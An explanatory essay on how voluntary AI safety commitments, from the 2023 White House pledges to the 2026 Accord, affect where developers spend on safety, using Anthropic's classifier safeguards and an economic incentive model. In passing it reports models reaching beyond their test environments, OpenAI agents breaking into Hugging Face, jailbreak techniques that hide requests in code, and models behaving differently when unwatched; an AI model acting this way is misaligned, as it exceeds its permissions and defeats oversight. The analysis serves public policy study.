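# How voluntary commitments affect where AI developers spend on safety

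## The pledges and what counts as safety spending

Voluntary commitments on AI safety are public promises that AI companies make, without being legally required to, about how they will build, test and release their models. Since July 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) have made several sets of these pledges, some alongside governments and some in their own documents. They have promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold back a model whose risks they cannot control.

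Most of what developers pledge takes money or staff time, or slows their work. But a company can promise more safety work without spending more on safety, because it can keep a promise by continuing what it already did or by moving people from one safety problem to another. So it matters both whether pledges change how much developers spend and whether they change what the money is spent on.

### What the companies promised

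The earliest of the large sets dates from 21 July 2023, when seven US companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments themselves are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

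- red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- build tools, such as watermarks, that show when sound or images came from an AI system;
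- publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
- prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The last of these, a promise to build more AI, is hard to count as safety work. The pledges about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, and the companies meant them to lapse once regulation covered the same issues.

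The text lists priority areas for red-teaming but specifies no sum of money or share of resources. Red-teamers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as discrimination. In two of the eight commitments, companies also pledged to "invest" in model weight security and "prioritize" research on societal risks, but the text gives no amount for either and doesn't specify what the research should take priority over.

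Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, this time including Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French developers. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories repeated most of the White House list and added a stronger pledge. Each would decide in advance what level of severe risk from a model was intolerable, check whether its models were approaching that level, and publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France. If a company could not bring the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

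The Seoul signatories promised to "continually invest" in their ability to do these things and to assign "sufficient resources" to the people responsible, again without giving a figure. The new paragraphs don't rank dangers either. They concern "severe risks", and each company largely works out for itself what those are. The companies agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. A company that did not want to publish its safety budget could plausibly rely on that exception.

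Some companies had already published the kind of document that the Seoul commitments called for. A frontier safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The developer tests a model for, for example, the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model passes a set level, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it or training it further. The usual priority areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Frameworks rarely state what the protections will cost, which depends on what the tests find and on whether the company rewrites the framework.

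The European Commission published the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Code is only partly a voluntary pledge. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it are legally binding under the EU's AI Act, and signing is one way of showing compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. It goes further than the other texts on resources in one respect, because signatories agree that management will ensure safety teams have suitable staff, money and computing power. How much is suitable depends on the risk, and the Code sets no minimum.

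The newest set of pledges is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an external evaluator, an outside body that tests models or inspects a developer's safety controls, makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

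The Accord's first layer names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also requires companies to keep their models from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways. This last requirement follows disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models reaching beyond their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. None of the four layers sets a spending amount or share. The signatories also did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a thorough audit and a light one could both satisfy the third layer.

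The companies later agreed to deadlines at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of that month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim for a board committee to have reviewed their compliance by then. A deadline makes it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has enough people or access to find anything.

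### Promising an amount, an activity or a result

Pledges differ in what a company has to do to keep them, and this affects what they can do to a budget.

Input pledges, which are promises to devote a stated amount or share of resources to safety, are rare. The best-known is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. More recently, Anthropic committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This commitment only partly fits the category, because it concerns economic disruption rather than the safety of the models. An outsider with access to the accounts could check whether either promise was kept, but could not tell from them whether the research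 was any good.

Most of the pledges companies have signed are process pledges, which are promises to carry out an activity. The White House commitment to red-team models before major releases is typical. A company that red-teams for two days and one that does it for two months can both say they kept the promise, though the second may have spent thirty times as much. The Seoul promise to "continually invest" arguably belongs here too, though it can be read as an input pledge that names no amount.

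An outcome pledge is a promise to keep a risk below a stated level, whatever the cost. The clearest case is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. It is also a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or release when safeguards are inadequate. On paper, outcome pledges are the most expensive kind because their cost has no upper limit, and a company might have to give up an entire model. In practice, the company sets the threshold and usually judges whether the model has crossed it, so it has a good deal of control over the cost.

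### What safety spending includes

Safety spending here means the staff, computing power and money that a developer uses to reduce harm from its models, and the delay and forgone revenue it accepts for the same purpose. This includes more than a research budget.

Safety spending includes staff, computing power and payments to outside organizations. The staff are researchers, red-teamers, security engineers and people who investigate misuse. Experiments on a large model need the same chips that could train its successor or serve paying customers, so a safety team can be well staffed but lack the computing power to do its work. Outside payments include grants to universities and, under the Accord, auditors' fees.

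Forgone revenue is what a company gives up when it turns away a customer or withholds a feature. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion the company took in over the first nine months of the year. Not all of it bears on safety, since some of those customers were probably rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. But it gives an idea of how much revenue a company could lose by strictly enforcing its own rules.

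Delay can cost more than any of these, and some rough arithmetic shows why. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported, which leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter, or some $180 million a day. Suppose that a safety team has 200 people and that each costs $1 million a year, everything included. The team costs $200 million a year. Now suppose that the company holds back a new model for a month. Its older models go on selling, so it loses nothing like a month's revenue. But if the delay costs it even 5% of that month's sales, the loss is about $270 million, more than the team costs in a year. (The team's size and cost and the 5% are assumptions for illustration; a developer with few customers would lose much less.)

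Besides losing sales, a developer that pauses training must still pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, Hindustan Times reported. The company could put idle chips to other uses, so a pause would not waste all of that money. Competitors may also win customers who do not come back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, attributed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to models that compared less well with OpenAI's, though he also mentioned a possible seasonal dip. This is one commentator's judgement, but it fits the general worry that falling a few months behind a rival can be expensive.

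Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. The cost of such a delay is mostly revenue that arrives later or never. Company accounts have no line for this cost, and measuring safety effort by counting researchers misses it too.

### Cheap, uncontested and unimportant

Critics of voluntary pledges often complain that companies do the easy things. "Easy" can mean that the work costs little, that nobody inside the company objects to it, or that it does little good, and these are separate properties.

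The White House commitment on model weights includes a promise to give access only to people whose jobs require it. Withdrawing everyone else's permissions costs little compared with training a model, and it is important because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and filters.

The rest of the same commitment can be very costly. Keeping weights safe from a well-funded attacker takes secure facilities, specialist staff and constant watch for disloyal insiders. Yet it is largely uncontested. The White House text has companies treating the weights as core intellectual property, and an executive with no interest in public safety would still want to stop a competitor from stealing them. (Very strict security may slow researchers down, and at that point the agreement inside the company could well end.)

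Safety work can also be cheap but contested, meaning that it conflicts with release dates, revenue or the company's public position. Publishing an embarrassing test result costs almost nothing, but it may frighten customers or contradict what the chief executive has been telling legislators. Money is often not the obstacle to contested work, so a bigger safety budget would not necessarily get it done.

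The importance of safety work depends on how much harm it prevents, and neither its price nor its popularity inside the company is a good guide to that.

### Spending that would not have happened otherwise

A pledge is best judged by the additional spending it causes. If a developer spends $300 million on safety after signing and would have spent $250 million anyway, the pledge added $50 million. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the developer would have spent without the pledge.

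Comparing spending before and after a pledge does not solve this, because the companies are growing so fast that their safety spending could rise sharply even without a pledge. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, and its computing and infrastructure costs were nearly four times as high. If safety spending had stayed a constant share of those costs, it would also have nearly quadrupled, with or without a pledge.

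Timing can sometimes help show whether a pledge caused spending. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", in the words of the UK government. OpenAI already had one. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* quotes a statement by Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, that refers to the Preparedness Framework the company adopted the year before. The Seoul commitments therefore cannot have caused OpenAI to write the first version, but they may have caused other signatories to write theirs and may have made OpenAI slower to abandon its own. Money that a pledge protects from cuts also counts as additional spending, and it is especially easy to miss because nothing visibly changes.

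Comparing signatories with non-signatories is not much use either, since most leading Western developers signed at Seoul and those that stayed out differ in many other ways. Some signatories would also have reasons to spend on safety without a pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

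Published budgets would narrow the uncertainty, but no frontier developer is known to publish a full one. Even a willing company would have trouble separating safety spending from product spending. The White House text describes robust red-teaming as essential for building successful products, and an engineer who stops a model from leaking customers' data is doing both safety work and product work. Researchers rely on what they can see, such as papers, job titles, disclosed computing power and the occasional announced sum. Each of these can rise while total effort stays the same. For example, a pledge that rewards work on one safety problem may draw people away from another, an effect known as crowding out. A count of papers on the favoured problem would then look like progress.

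Because there is so little direct evidence, close observers disagree about what pledges achieve. The most favourable view is that pledges move money into safety work, because a company that has made a public promise needs staff and systems to keep it and would damage its reputation by cutting them. A more sceptical view is that pledges do lead companies to put effort into safety, but into work that is cheap, visible or useful to the business, leaving too little for contested areas. Others hold that the most important thing a company can give to safety is time, and that no company will give up much of it while its competitors press ahead, so only a rule binding all of them could make a real difference.

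## The case that pledges move money into safety work

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that once a company has written down what it must do before releasing a dangerous model, it has in effect agreed to fund that work, and backing out gets more awkward as the release approaches. This argument doesn't assume that companies keep promises out of honour.

Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this view. According to Blockchain News, when the company reviewed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it counted two successes: its own teams had come to treat safety as a launch requirement, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic was judging its own policy, so its account is more useful for explaining the theory than as evidence for it.

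A year after companies signed the White House pledges of 2023, several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the pledges were a good first step. They said the pledges were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible laws in action. Transformer didn't name these people or say whether they were officials. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president for public policy at Amazon, said the commitments had been a foundation for much of the work with policymakers. If companies expect a pledge to become law, they have a reason to hire the necessary staff early.

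### From a written threshold to a budget

Suppose the head of a safety team wants thirty engineers to build filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Without a written policy, she has to persuade executives that the danger is real and that it matters more than the product team's plans for the same engineers. She may well lose, because the danger is much less certain than the product's revenue. If the company has promised not to release a model above a certain capability until the filters exist, building them becomes part of the launch budget, and the product team needs them too.

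The release date then sets a deadline. For example, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below its weapons threshold to need only the ordinary protections, but also saw some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that a model in the near future might cross the threshold, and it began preparing stronger protections for the next release before it knew whether it would need them.

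Uncertainty about a model's capabilities can also help the safety team get funding. When it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its policy requires the stronger protections both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. The closer a model gets to the threshold, the longer the testing takes. A company with safeguards ready can release the model while testing continues, but one without them has to wait. A month's delay can cost more than a safety team does in a year, so building the safeguards early may well be cheaper.

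This only works if executives believe the company really would hold the model back. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company has since weakened it.

An employee who thinks a launch is premature can also point to a paragraph in a published pledge instead of offering an opinion, and so can a journalist or an auditor. Companies cite pledges too. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, and said this supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord was probably only one of several reasons, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer, and California had just sued the company.

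In the last step, rivals copy the practice. A company may hesitate to spend on safety because a competitor that spends nothing could pull ahead, but it has less reason to worry if the competitor adopts the same safeguards. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It organised a meeting of biosecurity experts that Anthropic drew on when deciding which weapons threats to guard against. Anthropic also published details of its safeguards, partly so that other developers could use them.

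OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic's. These dates are consistent with the two companies copying Anthropic, but also with a simpler explanation, that all three had made pledges to the same government and were responding to it.

### What Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the first time it had used them. The release is an unusually well-documented case of a company acting on a written threshold.

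A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

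The policy set two standards for such a model. The deployment standard required the model to withstand persistent attempts to misuse it for weapons. To meet it, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, layer several defences, red-team them, fix any breaches quickly and keep monitoring. The security standard required the company to protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

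Anthropic chose these standards itself and could revise them. It issued version 2.2, the one it applied, on 14 May 2025, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

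The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic's advisers thought a would-be weapon-maker would need help over a long period and many conversations, so blocking a single fact mattered less than blocking a method that worked every time. Slower and more capable monitors also checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks and set up a vetting process so legitimate researchers could get exemptions.

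Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the model weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The company also restricted which software can run on staff computers and required extra review of some changes to sensitive code.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft. As an illustration, if the files came to one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it expected to reach that level of protection over time.

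The policy also included a staffing estimate, which is rare in these frameworks: Anthropic expected the security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. When the company activated the standard, 5.2% of employees worked in security or closely related roles, which it described as fulfilling its commitment on resources. This comes close to an input pledge, although the policy stated an expectation rather than a commitment, and the company landed near the bottom of the range. Without knowing the share before the policy, we can't tell how many of those people the policy added.

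### What the classifiers cost to run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described the research version of the system. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Those are serious drawbacks for a company that sells access to its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Anthropic employees, reports that these drawbacks limited how viable the system was to deploy. It is less clear how large they were in May 2025, when Anthropic deployed a version with Claude Opus 4. The company reported only that tests before production pointed to a "moderate" computing overhead.

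Later work made the system stronger and eventually far cheaper to run. Attackers had found that they could scatter pieces of a dangerous request through computer code, or get the model to answer in code words that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. In red-teaming, this version had fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the system it replaced, but it cost about 50% more to run.

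The researchers then used a classifier that needed little compute to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to one that needed more. Together with newer models and other efficiency gains, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

The final design saves more by using a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity the model already produces while writing an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. This version costs less than a fortieth as much as the expensive one, and Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1%. These figures roughly agree, since the expensive version's overhead is about 36% (1.5 times 23.7%), and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 0.05%.

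A supporter of pledges could argue that Anthropic's policy gave it a reason to deploy an expensive safeguard, and that paying for the safeguard gave its engineers a strong reason to make it cheaper. Rivals are also more likely to copy a safeguard that adds 1% to the cost of running a model than one that adds nearly 24%. Ordinary commercial pressure is enough to explain the cost-cutting, but the policy helps explain why Anthropic was running the classifiers in the first place.

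Computing power can be a misleading measure of a developer's safety effort. Going by these figures, Anthropic's classifiers came to use more than 90% less computing power while the protection improved.

OpenAI has made similar decisions under its own Preparedness Framework, which calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability. It treated a new release as High in biology in July 2025 and another as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, both times as a precaution, before it had firm evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Two competitors with separate frameworks have therefore accepted extra safeguards under uncertainty, which suggests that the mechanism isn't peculiar to Anthropic. However, these decisions don't show how much either company's budget changed.

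### Promises with sums attached

Some pledges name an amount, which makes them easier to check. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the grant at about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. Individual projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million.

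The grant clearly funds safety research, and OpenAI said its money would let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. From the researchers' point of view, then, it may well count as additional spending. It is less clear that the promise caused the spending, because a company decides on a grant like this and announces it at about the same time. Similarly, OpenAI signed a charter on children's safety in November 2026 and committed $2 million to related research, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

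The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. It set no time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending toward the $25 billion.

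Much of this money is for causes other than safety. By October 2026 the Foundation had announced at least these grants:

- $100 million for life sciences, announced in April;
- more than $130 million for AI resilience, which the Foundation was still finalising in June, according to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*;
- more than $125 million for public health datasets, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced in September;
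- $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

That comes to about $405 million, roughly a third of it for AI resilience. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Zaremba, who runs it, gave no breakdown. An even split among the four areas would put a little over $30 million into model safety, but the real figure could be much higher or lower.

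These are also announcements, not payments. The Foundation later wrote that it was ["well on our way"](#) to the $1 billion but gave no total.

The payments on record are much smaller. In 2024, the latest year with public tax data, the OpenAI Foundation paid out about $7.6 million, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). About a quarter of that went to safety: $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In 2025, the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits.

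Even the safety grants are not quite safety spending by a developer, because the Foundation is legally separate from the company. Most of the Foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion in early 2026. When the Foundation funds outside researchers, the company doesn't have to move any engineers or chips away from building models.

In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defend critical US services against cyberattack. It is offering AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This could prevent a lot of harm, but some of the $1 billion may be the value of OpenAI's own products rather than cash.

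### What the companies would have done anyway

Supporters of this view must show that the companies would not have built these safeguards without the pledges. The ASL-3 case provides the best evidence on this question, and the answer seems to differ by safeguard.

Anthropic would probably have adopted many of the security controls without the policy. It wrote that measures such as two-person approval and software restrictions follow established practice at other security-conscious organisations. It also had a commercial reason to protect its model weights, though without the policy it might have acted later or less thoroughly. The policy is more likely to have led to additional spending on the limits on outgoing data, because Anthropic described them as more specific to protecting model weights.

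The classifiers are probably the strongest candidate for safety spending that a pledge caused. They used computing power, annoyed some customers who asked harmless questions, and blocked a narrow class of requests that few paying customers make. But Anthropic had other reasons to want them. It would suffer badly if someone used Claude to make a weapon, and many of its staff joined because they worry about that.

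Supporters can also point to timing. Anthropic put classifiers into service in May 2025, about eight months before it published the version with 1% overhead. A company acting only on its own commercial interests might have waited for that version. If so, the policy brought protection several months earlier and led to additional spending on the staff time and computing power needed to provide it. That additional spending would be far less than the full cost of the safeguards.

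Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A budget request that executives rejected before the policy and approved because of it would strongly suggest that the policy moved money. So would a safeguard that a company dropped as soon as its policy no longer required it. Anthropic said it might do this with the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

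## The case that pledges settle on cheap and uncontested work

Sceptics of voluntary pledges object to the choice of work that the pledges cover. They can make this objection while accepting most of the story of Anthropic's classifiers, and without claiming that companies break their promises or that keeping them costs nothing.

On this argument, companies tend to promise what they already do, because they help write the pledges they sign. When a duty is vague, they meet it in the cheapest way that outsiders will accept. Managers assign people to visible work because governments, journalists and customers can only give credit for what they can see. So even if everyone acts in good faith, safety problems that are hard to see, or whose fixes would delay a product, get whatever is left.

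### Who wrote the 2026 Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a useful test of the claim that companies promise what they already do, because reporters found out who drafted it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the big AI companies could agree on, and sent a draft to other executives before they met the president, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Members of the administration also helped shape the text, as did Huang, according to a Politico report cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*.

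The government was more involved in drafting the 2023 terms, which Biden administration officials wrote in consultation with technology leaders. But *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the time, suggested that the companies might already be following most of them.

How much of the Accord was new differs from layer to layer, and from company to company.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks covering biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks before they pledged internal controls. Meta and xAI had promised at Seoul to write their own, and published them in 2025. The pledge's main addition is a duty to stop models from breaking into other systems. Three of the signatories already had strong reasons to work on this after recent incidents of their own.

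**A team that checks the controls.** AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every signatory already operates all four layers, but it gives no evidence. The companies later agreed to form their internal teams by the end of December 2026, which suggests that some of them had no such team or had one that didn't meet the description.

The White House Accord requires only that a company "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, according to the wording Republic World quotes, though Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, describes it as committing companies to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. The quoted requirement is less than Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered. Both had recently promised to embed external evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.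 Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had also included a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company was following its procedures. The requirement may be a real addition for the other four companies, because letting outsiders test a finished model, as some of them had done, is not the same as letting them check whether the company's controls work.

OpenAI's board turned its safety and security committee into an independent oversight body in September 2024. It is less clear how many other developers had an equivalent body.

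So the Accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, and possibly a good deal for the other companies. This fits the more cautious reporting better than AI Central's claim. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, *some* of the measures.

The companies' omissions may be better evidence for the sceptics. None of the four layers commits a company to hold back a model, although five of the six signatories had made that promise at Seoul. The layers also don't mention the pace of development, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent September calling for it to slow. AI Central points out that the companies signed up to less than they had been demanding in public.

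One explanation is that a voluntary text has to be acceptable to its least willing signatory. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Even so, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch and didn't sign. On this account, the content of a pledge depends less on who writes it than on how many companies have to agree, so government officials might have produced much the same text.

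There is also a less charitable explanation. The Accord leaves open turning its four layers into law, and AI Central argues that the signatories have in effect written rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors would have to pay to meet. If so, the work is cheap only for companies that have already paid for it.

The signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards is probably more likely to change something than any of the Accord's four layers. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, noted that companies that coordinate on safety risk breaking antitrust law, and that the Accord might give them some protection. A shared standard could cover work that no company wants to pay for alone, though the text doesn't indicate what the standards will be.

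### What vague wording allows

Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, observed that Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement describes what companies "should" do and has no legal weight. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News) reported that it also contains no penalties.

Each company picks its own auditor, presumably pays the fee, and can decide how much the auditor sees. The findings go to a committee of the company's board. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to keep the work narrow and the criticism mild. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, which would remove part of this problem.

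But companies don't always choose the cheapest option. OpenAI gave access to four outside evaluators in November 2026, when a single one would have satisfied the Accord. And when Anthropic first deployed its classifiers, it accepted a computing overhead that a company looking for the minimum could have avoided with a weaker filter. (Its policy was more specific than the Accord, which left less room for a cheap reading, but Anthropic had written that policy itself.)

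A vague duty seems to set a low minimum, while other pressures, such as the lawsuit and the incidents that OpenAI faced, determine how much more a company does. A company would probably stay closer to the minimum if nobody were watching it, or on safety problems that have not yet embarrassed anyone.

### Rewarding the work that outsiders can see

The claim about visible work is the most worrying of the three because, if it is right, a pledge could be worse than no pledge. A similar claim is well known in economics.

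Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their example is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores but also, out of professional pride, encourages curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measures. A larger bonus leads the teacher to spend more time drilling pupils for the test. If the teacher's hours are limited, that leaves less time for everything else.

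The employer should therefore offer a weaker bonus than the value of test scores alone would justify. In the simplest version of the model, the employer starts with the benefit of one more unit of the measured task and subtracts the benefit of the unmeasured work that the worker drops to do it. The bonus shrinks further if the measurement is noisy, because workers dislike pay that depends on luck. If the loss is larger than the gain, the best bonus is zero or negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger.

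An AI developer is in a similar position to the teacher, except that the public rewards it with a better reputation. A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on whether the developer's resources are limited.

Suppose a lab does two kinds of safety work. Visible work, *a*, might be publishing test results for each new model. Hidden work, *b*, might be checking whether models used inside the company behave differently when nobody is watching. The lab values the two at 6√*a* + 6√*b*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Every unit costs 1.

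The lab adds work until the value of another unit falls to its cost, which is 1. Another unit of visible work is worth 3/√*a*, which equals 1 when *a* is 9. The same calculation applies to hidden work, so the lab chooses 9 units of each and spends 18.

A pledge then doubles the reward for visible work to 12√*a*. Another unit is worth 6/√*a*, which falls to 1 only when *a* reaches 36. If the lab can hire more people, it raises visible work to 36 and leaves hidden work alone, because the pledge has changed neither the value nor the cost of hidden work. If the lab has a fixed budget of 18, it moves people from hidden to visible work until the last unit of each is worth the same, which happens when it does four times as much visible work as hidden work.

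To see who gains, suppose society values the work at 6√*a* + 18√*b*, which gives hidden work three times the weight the lab gives it.

| | Visible work | Hidden work | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 9 | 9 | 72 |
| After the pledge, if the budget can grow | 36 | 9 | 90 |
| After the pledge, if the budget stays at 18 | 14.4 | 3.6 | about 57 |

The same pledge leaves society better protected in one case and worse protected in the other, but an outsider who saw only the visible work would record an improvement in both.

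Real budgets usually fall between these extremes. In the example, the budget would have to grow by 60%, from 18 to 28.8, to bring the value to society back to 72. The better case is not an especially good use of money, because the lab spends 27 more and society gains 18. If the lab had put those 27 units into hidden work, the value to society would have been 126.

The dispute is largely over whether a developer's safety staff and computing power are fixed. In the weeks before a launch they more or less are, because a company can't quickly hire someone who knows how to look for deception in a large model, and other teams have already claimed the chips. Over a few years they clearly aren't fixed at a company like Anthropic, whose computing costs nearly quadrupled in twelve months. But the scarcest resource may be the few senior researchers who understand the hardest problems, rather than money.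 However large the budget, those researchers could easily spend much of their time preparing documents for auditors.

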